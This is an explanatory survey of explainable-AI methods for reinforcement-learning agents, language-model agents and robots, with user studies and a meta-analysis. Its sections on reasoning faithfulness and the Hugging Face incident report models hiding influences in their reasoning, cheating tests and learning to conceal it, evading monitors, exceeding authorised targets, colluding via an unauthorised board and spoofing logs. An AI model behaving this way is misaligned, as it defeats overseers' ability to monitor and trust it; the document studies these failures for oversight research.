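The accuracy of the bars depends on the method used to learn them. Juozapaitis and colleagues found a failure in HRA, an earlier method that learns each component as if the agent will pursue only that kind of reward from then on. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. The bars showed that it expected extra gold from every move except the one that would take the treasure and end the game. The gold estimate was based on the agent fetching the gold, and the treasure estimate on it taking the treasure. Adding them counted both rewards, although the agent collected neither.

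Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component assuming that the agent will next take the action with the best total. They proved that the components converge to the correct values when the problem is small enough for a table to hold every state. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but a simple network's estimates came close to the true values in the grid world.

The displays also revealed faults in a simulated moon lander. Near the landing pad, avoiding a crash hardly influenced the agent's choices. It responded almost entirely to shaping rewards, which are extra points that developers add to guide training. Here the agent earned them for slowing down and approaching the pad. In another version, the agent expected large positive rewards from a speed penalty, which can only be negative. The researchers traced this error to the software that adjusts the network's weights.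 These were case studies by the method's developers, so they show what an expert can find with it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to another broad class of learning algorithms, again as a tool for developers.

### The Oregon State experiment

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such bars help non-experts. The 124 participants were people at Oregon State University who did not study computer science and had never taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple battle game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. Any quarter of the map could hold an enemy fort, a tank, or a friendly city that the agent would lose points for damaging.

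Participants saw one of four displays: the game alone, with reward bars, with heat maps of what influenced each estimate, or with both. The researchers made the heat maps by changing one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the estimate changed. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and any explanation their display included. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

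People who saw everything described the agent significantly better than those who saw only the game. Reward bars made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who had them with everyone who did not. The same comparison for heat maps was not significant (p = 0.086), but 10 of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen the maps.

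Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, spotted a fault that the researchers called paranoia. The network predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when the agent was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent had explored by making random moves, some of which hit friendly units. The bars accurately showed the network's estimates, but the estimates were wrong because they still allowed for random moves, which the agent had stopped making after training.

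Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At the fourth, 77% of participants guessed wrong, many because they expected the agent to attack a weak tank that threatened its allies. In three decisions, participants with no displays predicted best, sometimes by applying a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", and those with every display predicted worst. Using every display was also slow, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

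### Choosing which moments to show

Reward bars explain one decision at a time. Someone choosing between two self-driving cars needs to know how each behaves in many situations, and hours of video would consist mostly of uneventful driving. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm that picks out the moments worth watching. It scores the importance of a state as

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

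In the battle example, the importance is 3 − 1 = 2. A state in which one action is worth 40 and another −10 has an importance of 50, because a mistake there would be much worse. The algorithm runs the agent through 50 games and keeps the five most important states, replacing the least important of them whenever it finds a more important one. It shows each as a clip of 40 consecutive states, so the viewer sees what happened before and after it.

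Amir and Amir tested the clips with three agents trained on 200, 400 or 2,000 games of a version of Pac-Man. The best agent averaged 3,826 points and the worst 2,262. Forty people saw clips of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The opening clips misled people in what should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on and so looked reckless.

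The five most important moments can be nearly identical. A second version of the algorithm therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever is more important. In a test with 48 people, this roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct choice in the hardest comparison. In both experiments, people's confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had chosen correctly, perhaps because viewers of a short summary can't tell what it omits.

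The summary may omit serious problems, because the importance score comes from the agent's own estimates. Suppose a driving agent has learned nothing about pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, it will value braking and continuing about equally, so the state will score close to zero and never appear in the summary. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important. They also warn that the score makes little sense where many actions are available, since one absurd option the agent would never take can make an ordinary state look critical.

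*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may also behave alike in their most important moments but differ greatly in ability. It proposes showing the moments when the two would act differently, and in its tests people identified the better agent more often this way than with HIGHLIGHTS. *Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combines clips of an agent's behavior with an account of its reasons, and reports significant benefits for both methods.

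### Causal answers to why and why not

A clip shows what the agent did, and reward bars show what it expected to gain, but neither shows how the action was supposed to produce the gain. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) show this link with a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine quantities to track.

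People draw the graph by hand. In it, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. The program saves the agent's experiences during training and uses them to estimate the strength of each link, for example how the number of workers affects the number of depots after a building action.

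To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the links from the action to the rewards. If the chain is long, it reports only the first and last links. To answer "Why did you not build barracks?", it works out the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice and compares them with the actual ones. In the published example, the agent has one depot, and barracks would have been the better choice if it had three. The program answers that a supply depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings. The answer omits the number three, which the player could have used to predict when the agent would build barracks.

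Madumal and colleagues showed 120 people clips from a recorded game, then asked them to predict the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none, so a participant could score 8 out of 16 by answering "I don't know" every time.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.9 |
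| More detailed causal graph | 10.2 |
| Which quantity an action is likely to increase | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

The simpler causal graph did significantly better than the last two conditions, even when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know". It did not significantly increase trust. Participants could ask both why and why-not questions, so the experiment does not show which kind of answer helped.

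The graph describes how the game works, but the agent never uses it. Madumal and colleagues tested how well the graph's equations predicted the agent's actions. They were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. Even in StarCraft II, an accurate prediction does not prove that the agent built the depot for the stated reason. The agent could have learned to build depots at a certain point in every game, and the program would give the same answer. Somebody also has to supply a correct graph, which is much easier for nine quantities than for a city street. Researchers are still developing the approach, most recently in *CausalXRL* (2026).

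### After-action review for AI

People may not know how to use an explanation even when it contains the error they are looking for. A group at Oregon State therefore adapted the US Army's after-action review to assess software. A facilitator first explains the domain and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the assessor states what happened, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions. In earlier studies without a comparison group, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that participants felt the procedure helped them organise their thoughts.

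Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then tested it with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Thirty-three followed the procedure and 32 did not. Both groups saw the same explanations of an agent that had lost a game.

This agent planned ahead, so its predictions could be displayed. It predicted the opponent's replies and the resulting states two rounds ahead, then chose the action with the best chance of winning. The display showed five of the 20 actions it had considered, with the predicted states and outcomes. The researchers selected ten errors the agent had made and exaggerated some that were hard to see. In one, it predicted that the enemy would gain two immortals, a type of soldier, in one round, although the enemy had only one building that could produce them. In another, it gave one move a 99% chance of winning and a nearly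 identical move a 0.1% chance.

| Average result | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched one of the errors | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were significant, and the group with the procedure did better on every one of the ten errors, but it still missed more than three-quarters of them. The researchers had told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, so the low share of matching reports is less serious than it seems. Participants using the procedure answered more questions, could label the errors they found, and had to finish with one predicted future before moving to the next. The study shows that these changes together helped, but not which of them did.

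### Reading the transcript of a language-model agent

An agent built on a large language model leaves a transcript that anyone can read. It contains the messages the agent sends and receives, its tool calls (requests for other software to do something, such as run a program or search the web), and often the reasoning the agent writes before acting. But transcripts can be long, and when several agents work together for hours, the line that explains a failure may be one among thousands.

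*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a research tool for developers of multi-agent systems. It lists the messages between agents, lets a user pause the run and send a message to one agent or all of them, and draws an overview of the conversation. The user can also return to an earlier point, edit a message and let the agents continue from there.

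Suppose a team of agents books a hotel for the wrong week. The developer finds that one agent misread the date in its twelfth message, rewinds to that message, corrects the date and runs the rest again. If the agents now book the right week, the misreading was probably the cause. One rerun is weak evidence, though, because language models' output is partly random, so the agents might have booked the right week without the correction. The developer could run the original and edited versions ten times each and compare how often each fails. Debrief used this method on its simulated pilot. Both cases need a copy of the situation, because rewinding a conversation does not undo real actions such as a hotel booking.

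The non-profit laboratory Transluce released Docent in 2025 for studying large collections of runs. A user describes a behaviour in plain English, such as "the agent gave up without trying the tests", and a language model searches the transcripts for it and groups similar cases. The model can miss or misread cases, so users have to check its findings against the transcripts. Users can also alter a run and try it again. Commercial services such as LangSmith, which companies use to monitor working products, display each run as a nested list of model and tool calls with their inputs and results.

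### Is the written reasoning faithful?

A log of tool calls, if nobody has tampered with it, shows what an agent did. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence because, like the rationales that language models write for physicians, it can leave out what influenced the model.

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave other reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later put hints in questions for models trained to reason at length before answering. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7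 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

The best evidence in favour comes from harder tasks, in which a model needs the written steps to reach its answer. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone. The model often wrote that it was going to fool the tests. However, when the researchers trained a model to avoid such statements, it learned to cheat without writing about it. That is a reason not to train models on how their reasoning looks. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

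These results concern slightly different properties. A faithful explanation has to report the real causes of an action. Reasoning can leave out a good deal and still be useful to a monitor, which needs only enough information to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI measures the second property, which it calls monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the written reasoning "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

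By that measure, OpenAI's newest model is a step backwards. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as the technology news site The Stack notes. One argument for relying on written reasoning had been that models could not easily shape it, and OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning when asked to. But according to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to 60.9% in Astra.

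OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. It says the findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a test described in *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Both can be true because a model can break fewer rules and also leave less evidence when it does. The less a model's reasoning reveals, the more users have to rely on OpenAI's tests of behaviour, which cover only the situations OpenAI thought to include.

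### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators then had to explain the agents' behaviour largely from transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

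The records were good enough to reconstruct the main events. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they had found a general way to cheat on the test, and then spent days trying to trick the program that scored it. The written reasoning also helped answer questions that a list of actions could not. In a comment that The Code reposted, one of the investigators says they got a fairly good overall picture of how the agents thought about helping one another, what deception they engaged in, and whether they knew that people would not want this.

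Individual transcripts were less dependable. The agents had tried to tamper with logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The board held more than 70,000 messages, so the investigators also used AI systems to help read them. They had no strong reason to think those systems would sabotage the work, but they expect such investigations to get harder.

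The transcripts could not show why the agents had become inclined to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants a fuller investigation to answer, including whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would need the training records to answer the first question, and would have to rerun the agents under changed conditions to answer the second.

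## How does a robot explain what it did and why it failed?

Someone who finds a delivery robot stopped across a hospital corridor may have a minute to understand the situation, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days and a large collection of transcripts. The person in the corridor needs to know whether it is safe to squeeze past and whether they can do anything to get the robot moving again.

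A robot records plenty of data, but little of it is in words. Its cameras and laser scanners produce new readings many times a second, and several layers of software act on them. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) uses a simulated robot that moves an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The software divides this task into seven kinds of action, including driving to the table, recognising the carton, finding a way to grip it and lifting it. Lower-level software plans the arm's movements and drives the motors.

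A fault in one place often shows up as a failure somewhere else. If the robot can't recognise the carton, the carton may be missing or hidden behind a bottle. On a real robot, the camera lens could also be dirty or a cable loose. The log may record the same recognition failure in every case, even though a hidden carton requires moving the bottle and a dirty lens requires cleaning. A "no path found" message is also ambiguous, because the software that plans the arm's movements may have run out of time before finding a path that exists.

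### Early summaries and answers

Brooks, Shultz and colleagues worked on summarizing a robot's record of its own states for its operator (*Towards State Summarization for Autonomous Robots*, 2010). An operator who has looked away from a search-and-rescue robot for ten minutes would rather read a summary than ten minutes of sensor readings.

*Explaining robot actions* (Lomas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the US defence company Lockheed Martin, described a system that let people ask a robot about particular actions. If someone asked, "Why did you turn left there?", the robot could answer, "I detected a person at the end of the hallway." The robot planned with mathematical representations that most people could not understand, so much of the work was translating them.

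The answer identifies what triggered the turn but does not justify it. The robot may have turned to avoid a collision or to give the person more room, and someone who thinks it should have gone straight would need to know which.

### One route, 36 descriptions

People also want different amounts of detail. The CoBots, wheeled robots at Carnegie Mellon University, carried objects between offices and accompanied visitors to meetings. By 2017 they had driven more than 1,200 km (Veloso, Selvaraj and Perera, 2017, *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*). *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) presents a way for a CoBot to describe its routes, with three settings.

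| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Abstraction: the vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; turns and straight stretches; landmarks such as rooms and corridors |
| Locality: the part of the route | All of it; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity: the amount of detail | One description of the whole; one for each floor; one for each stretch |

In one example, the robot travels from an office on the third floor to an office on the seventh. A researcher who chooses landmarks, the whole route and full detail gets an account with seven steps: the first office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge between buildings, a kitchen, another corridor and the second office. A visitor who walked with the robot only on the seventh floor can get the summary "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

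The program produces both from the same route. It labels the points on the route with the chosen vocabulary, selects the part the user asked about, divides it into segments, fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

Rosenthal and colleagues tried all 36 combinations of settings on 24 random routes. The detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the shortest type averaged 10 to 18. The settings therefore change the text, but the test involved no readers, so it doesn't show whether people would find the version intended for them useful.

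The researchers' intended users included an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. The program can tell this person the route and how long it took, which would reveal a delay, but it has no template for describing the cause, such as a closed door or a long wait for the elevator.

### From a policy to a sentence

A route is a list of places, so it is fairly easy to put into words. A robot's policy is harder to describe, especially if the robot learned it. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a method for explaining both ordinary control code and learned policies, including neural networks.

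The programmer first marks which functions in the code are actions and which variables describe the situation. While the robot runs, software records which action it takes in which state. The programmer also supplies concepts, each with a test that is true or false in any state and a phrase to describe it, such as "my gripper is empty". The user can ask when the robot does something, what it does under certain conditions, or why it did not do something.

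Suppose a factory robot takes parts from a conveyor belt and puts them in a bin. It has three concepts: whether the camera detects a part, whether the gripper is empty and whether the conveyor is running. These make eight possible situations, and the software records the following behaviour:

| | Conveyor running | Conveyor stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Part detected, gripper empty | Picks up the part | Picks up the part |
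| Part detected, gripper full | Goes to the bin | Goes to the bin |
| No part detected, gripper empty | Waits | Waits |
| No part detected, gripper full | Goes to the bin | Goes to the bin |

A worker asks, "When do you pick up the part?" The software finds the two situations in which the robot does this and writes them as one logical expression:

(part AND empty AND running) OR (part AND empty AND NOT running)

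The two halves differ only in the conveyor, and the robot does the same thing either way, so the expression shortens to

part AND empty

The software joins the phrases for these concepts into a sentence, such as "I pick up the part when I detect a part and my gripper is empty." A person could do this by hand with three concepts, but twenty concepts allow more than a million combinations, so Hayes and Shah used a standard algorithm for simplifying logical expressions.

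When someone asks why the robot did not act, the software compares the current situation with those in which the robot would have acted. If the camera detects a part but the gripper is full, the only relevant difference is the full gripper, so the robot answers that it did not pick up the part because its gripper was not empty.

Leaving out the conveyor shortens the answer, but a worker who wants to reach into the machine may wrongly assume that the robot stays still when the conveyor stops. The answer implies that the robot can still move, since it will pick up any part it detects, but only a careful reader would notice. "What do you do when the conveyor is stopped?" is a safer question because the answer has to mention the robot's movement.

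The software should leave the conveyor out of its explanation only if it has records of the robot with the conveyor stopped. If its records cover only the left-hand column of the table, "part and empty" and "part, empty and running" fit them equally well, and choosing the shorter one is a guess.

The concepts also limit the answers. If a learned policy responds to the brightness of the image but the software has no concept for brightness, it will describe the behaviour in terms of parts and grippers. That description can match everything the robot did without giving the real reason. And if a failed sensor reports a full gripper, the answer will be wrong about the gripper, as the smart home's explanation was about the fridge.

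Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on several types of controller and proposed that it could help non-experts diagnose faults. The demonstrations show that the method can produce usable sentences, but they don't measure how many faults a worker would find using those sentences.

### When the instructions cannot all be followed

Sometimes a robot works properly but has been asked to do something impossible. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that checks for this before the robot moves. The system translates English instructions into temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and tries to generate a controller guaranteed to satisfy them. If no such controller exists, it looks for a short explanation.

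An example from Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, starts with the instruction to carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms. Suppose there are three rooms, and the hospital adds that the robot must stay out of public areas and must return to the kitchen after each delivery. On the map, the only way to room 3 is through the lobby, which is public. In temporal logic, two of the requirements are

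- eventually (robot in room 3)
- always NOT (robot in a public area)

Each is possible by itself, and they conflict only because of the map. If the robot reported only "task impossible", a nurse would have to find this out by trial and error.

A simple way to find the conflict is to remove one requirement at a time and check again:

1. Without the return to the kitchen, the task is still impossible, so the system leaves this requirement out of the explanation.
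2. Without the deliveries to rooms 1 and 2, the task is still impossible, so these drop out too.
3. Without the delivery to room 3, the task becomes possible, so this requirement stays.
4. Without the ban on public areas, the task also becomes possible, so the ban stays.

The robot can now explain that it cannot deliver to room 3 because the only route goes through the lobby and the robot has to stay out of public areas. The nurse can allow it into the lobby for deliveries or personally deliver that meal. If the instructions contained a second conflict, the system would find it when it checked the revised instructions.

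A task can also be impossible to guarantee because it depends on what other people do. Suppose the door to room 2 is sometimes closed and the robot can't open it. No controller can guarantee the delivery, even though the instructions are consistent, because someone might keep the door closed forever. The explanation has to mention the door, and the nurse can then add the assumption that someone will eventually open it. With that assumption, the system can generate a controller, but the delivery is guaranteed only if the assumption holds.

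This method can explain the conflict itself very reliably, because the explanation comes from the same logic that generates the controller. But it depends on a correct translation from English, a correct map and working hardware, and it can't explain why the robot dropped a tray.

In a later paper, Lignos, Marcus and colleagues used a simulated search-and-rescue robot to test how well the system understood people's language. They demonstrated the feedback about impossible tasks on a hospital example but didn't test it with users, which leaves open whether it would help nurses choose better repairs.

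### What an untrained helper needs to know

The kitchen robot from the beginning of this section fails while carrying out a sound plan, and it can't recover without help. Das and colleagues wanted to know what such a robot should tell a helper with no training in robotics. They compared four kinds of message with no message at all.

| Content of the message | Message when the carton is hidden |
|---|---|
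| The failed action | The robot could not find the carton |
| The failed action and its cause | The robot could not find the carton because it is hidden from view |
| The last successful action and the failed one | The robot finished scanning the objects here but could not find the carton |
| All three | The robot finished scanning the objects here but could not find the carton because it is hidden from view |

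The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who identified every failure correctly before seeing any explanations. The other 70 were in five groups of 13 to 15. They all watched the robot succeed three times, then saw six failures without explanations and 12 more with their group's message. For each failure, they identified the cause and suggested a solution. The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved between the first set of failures and the second.

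Explanations that included the cause helped most. People who read them improved significantly more at identifying failures than people who read only about actions (p = 0.014) or had no explanation (p = 0.001). This partly tested reading, since they had just been given the cause. Suggesting a solution is a better test of understanding. People who read the cause also improved more at this than those without an explanation (p = 0.007), though the overall effect of including the cause fell just short of significance.

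Das and colleagues recommend messages with all three parts, though the evidence for including the last successful action is weaker. Groups that read about that action did better than the group with no explanation, but the paper doesn't report a significant advantage over groups whose explanations left it out. The full message helped most with faults inside the robot, which people could not see in the pictures.

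Somebody wrote these messages by hand, but a robot in a home could not rely on a person to do that. The researchers trained a neural network to write the full message from the robot's state, including nearby objects, their distances and the status of each action. They trained it on 60 simulations in the kitchen and tested it on 12 in an office. On average, ten trained versions of the network produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time.

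Some of its mistakes would waste a helper's time. It sometimes explained a failure as an object being too far away when the cause was an error in the robot's controller. A person who believed this would push the object closer, and the robot would fail again.

In a second online experiment, 41 people saw the office failures with the network's messages, the handwritten ones or none. The network's messages made people significantly better at identifying failures than no messages did. For identifying solutions, the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.06), while the improvement from the handwritten messages was (p = 0.04). Das and colleagues conclude that the two kinds were equally effective, but groups of 12 to 15 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The team had also picked the best of the ten networks by its results on the same office simulations, so a network would probably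 do worse in a new building.

Both experiments used pictures of a simulated robot, and each failure had one cause and one remedy. A real robot can have a jammed wheel and a low battery at the same time, and a person standing beside it can look behind the bottle for the carton.

### The display that people trusted

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) taught a two-armed Baxter robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019, *A tale of two explanations*). They recorded 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. Force matters because the important step, pressing down on the cap while twisting it, can look the same as just twisting it.

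The robot learned two models from the demonstrations. A neural network used the forces on the gripper to predict the next action. A grammar defined the possible sequences of actions, much as the grammar of a language does for words. For example, it might allow "grasp, push, twist, pull" but not a sequence that starts with a pull. At each step, the robot combined the network's prediction with the grammar to choose an action.

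UCLA's *In Robots We Trust?* describes an experiment in which 150 students, split into five groups, watched videos of the robot. One group saw only the video. Each of the others also saw the steps from the grammar, the forces on the gripper, both, or a short text summary. After two demonstrations, the students rated how much they trusted the robot. They then watched new videos without explanations and predicted each action from a list of eight.

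| What the students saw | Trust, out of 100 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48% |
| Video with text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Video with forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Video with steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Video with steps and forces | 82.6 | 64% |

The live display of steps accounted for almost all of the gain in trust. Adding the forces to it raised trust by only 0.7 points and left predictions about the same. But the forces were important to the robot's performance. Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* reports that the robot opened bottles most successfully when it used both models. A designer who chose what to display by its effect on trust could therefore leave out information that the robot needed to do the job well. That would serve a technician poorly, because a broken force sensor could ruin the robot's performance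 before any odd step appeared in the list.

Students who read the text summary predicted the robot's actions better than those who saw only the video, but trusted it slightly less. The ratings varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 16 to 23 points, so small differences between the averages mean little.

The students gave only one rating, after two demonstrations, so the study can't show whether the display would have helped them stop trusting a robot that was about to fail. The robot was physical, but the students watched it on video and did not have to trust it with their own medicine.

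### Failure explanations from language models

Templates and models trained to write messages can explain only the faults their developers prepared them for. A language model is trained on text that describes many more ways for things to go wrong. *REFLECT* (2023) describes a system that turns a robot's sensor data into a written summary and prompts a language model to explain what went wrong.

The lowest level of the summary describes what the robot saw and heard, the next picks out important events, and the highest lists the task's subgoals and the situation at the end of each. The language model starts with the subgoals and looks up details only where something failed.

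Suppose a robot has to boil an egg. The first subgoal is to put the egg in a pot, but the description of the scene at that point includes no egg in the pot. Earlier, the gripper closed on the egg, the microphone picked up a crack, and the gripper was empty a moment later. From these events, the model infers that the robot dropped the egg. If every subgoal had succeeded but the water was still cold, the model would check the plan for a mistake, such as a missing step to turn on the stove.

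The explanation then goes to a planning program, which writes new steps, such as fetching another egg. Both the person and the robot therefore use the explanation, so the robot's developers can test it by having the robot follow the new plan. If the robot still fails, the diagnosis may have been wrong.

The researchers built a collection of failures in simulation and with a real robot arm. REFLECT did better on it than the alternatives they tried, including versions of itself with parts removed. But the language model works only from the summary. If a worn rubber pad let the egg slip, and no sensor measures wear, the explanation can include the drop, but any reason it gives is a guess, which may be worded as confidently as the rest.

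RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), uses a language model to narrate a robot's actions as it works. It selects key events, adds them to a running account, and uses that account to analyse failures and help a person get the robot going again. The researchers measured how often its explanations matched the true cause of a failure, and report that it outperformed REFLECT. However, their robot had no microphone, so they ran REFLECT without the sound it normally uses, which they acknowledge may have affected its results.

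### Robots that write before they move

In these systems, the language model explains movements that other software chose. Since 2024, researchers have also trained models that produce both text and movements. Zawalski and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write out a plan, the current step, the positions of objects and the direction to move before choosing an action, a method they called embodied chain-of-thought reasoning. The model's success rate on difficult new tasks was 28 percentage points higher than that of a similar model that acted without writing.

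The user can also correct the written steps. If a robot reaches for the wrong cup, the user can check the steps to see whether it misread the instruction or mislocated the cup, change the line containing the mistake and let the model continue. If the robot then reaches for the right cup, that line affected the action. The steps may still omit other causes, as the written reasoning of language models can.

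Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in September 2025, also writes plain-language reasoning before and during a task, such as sorting laundry by colour. Google offered it to selected partners. In January 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, a model for self-driving research that outputs a planned path and the written reasons for it. Nvidia intended developers to use it to train smaller models, not to run it directly in cars.

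Generating this text takes time, so a robot can write a paragraph before it folds a shirt, but not while a glass is slipping from its gripper. Fast reactions usually come from a lower control layer that produces no text, so the text is least likely to cover the moments that startle bystanders most.

### Correcting a robot aloud

With many robots of this kind, a person can speak instead of editing text. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Shi and colleagues divided the work between two models. The upper model generates short English commands based on the scene, such as "pick up the sponge", and the lower model turns each command into movements. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a person says something like "move a little to the left", which replaces the upper model's command.

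The correction takes effect immediately but applies only to that moment. The researchers therefore saved the corrections and retrained the upper model on them, so that it would issue better commands by itself. They tested the method on a physical two-armed robot with tasks such as packing items into a bag.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a similar division in Hi Robot (2025). Its upper model can also interpret remarks that aren't commands. If the robot is clearing a table and the user says "that's not trash", the model has to identify which object the user means and choose what to do with it instead.

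Neither system requires the robot to explain itself first, because the user can see the mistake. This is quick, but the user may correct the robot's movement without fixing the cause of the mistake. If a robot keeps missing a cup because its camera has slipped in its mount, telling it to "move left" will fix one attempt, but the robot will miss again. After retraining, it may learn to aim left even when someone has straightened the camera. A spoken correction also helps only if the lower model can already carry out the instruction, and it can't fix a mechanical fault such as a loose gripper.

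### What robots in homes and factories do

Commercial robots mostly use much simpler explanations. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, stops when hair jams its brushes and plays a recorded message asking the owner to clean them. Industrial robots display numbered fault codes, which a technician looks up in a manual. Das and colleagues describe giving no explanation as the standard for robots in use, but these products are exceptions.

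The vacuum cleaner's message would do well by the standard of the kitchen experiment because it tells the owner what to do. It works because the machine has few common faults, so its makers could write a remedy for each one in advance. That would be harder for a robot that cooks. Even for a vacuum cleaner, a fixed message can be wrong. If the owner has cleaned the brushes twice and hears the same recording again, the motor may be broken.

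A screen in Waymo's driverless taxis shows passengers the road and the vehicles and pedestrians the car has detected. A passenger whose taxi stops for no obvious reason may see a cyclist on the screen and understand why it stopped. If the screen shows an empty road, the car probably stopped for some other reason, and the passenger can press a button to speak to a person.

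## Do explanations help people find a system's errors?

Explanations have so far brought only a small benefit, on average, to people using an AI system's advice. Researchers have long hoped that explanations would help people tell good advice from bad, since someone who takes advice on a loan or a scan may not know when it is wrong. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of tasks in which people choose between set answers. People who had an AI's advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people working alone, a moderate gain, but only 0.09 better than people who had advice without an explanation. If scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around the average, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is less than one point.

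Even this figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, the researchers do not report how they assigned people to groups. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

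Haag pooled results on accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct. Accuracy rises when people reject more of a system's wrong answers or accept more of its right ones, so the pooled average does not show whether people caught more errors.

### Four outcomes

Studies of explanations measure at least four different things, and success on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

| Outcome | Usual measure |
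|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of usefulness, satisfaction or trust, often from 1 to 5 |
| Predicting the system | Share of new cases in which people correctly say what the system will do |
| Catching its errors | Share of wrong answers that people reject, alongside the share of right answers they reject |
| Repairing it | The system's accuracy on new cases before and after people's changes |

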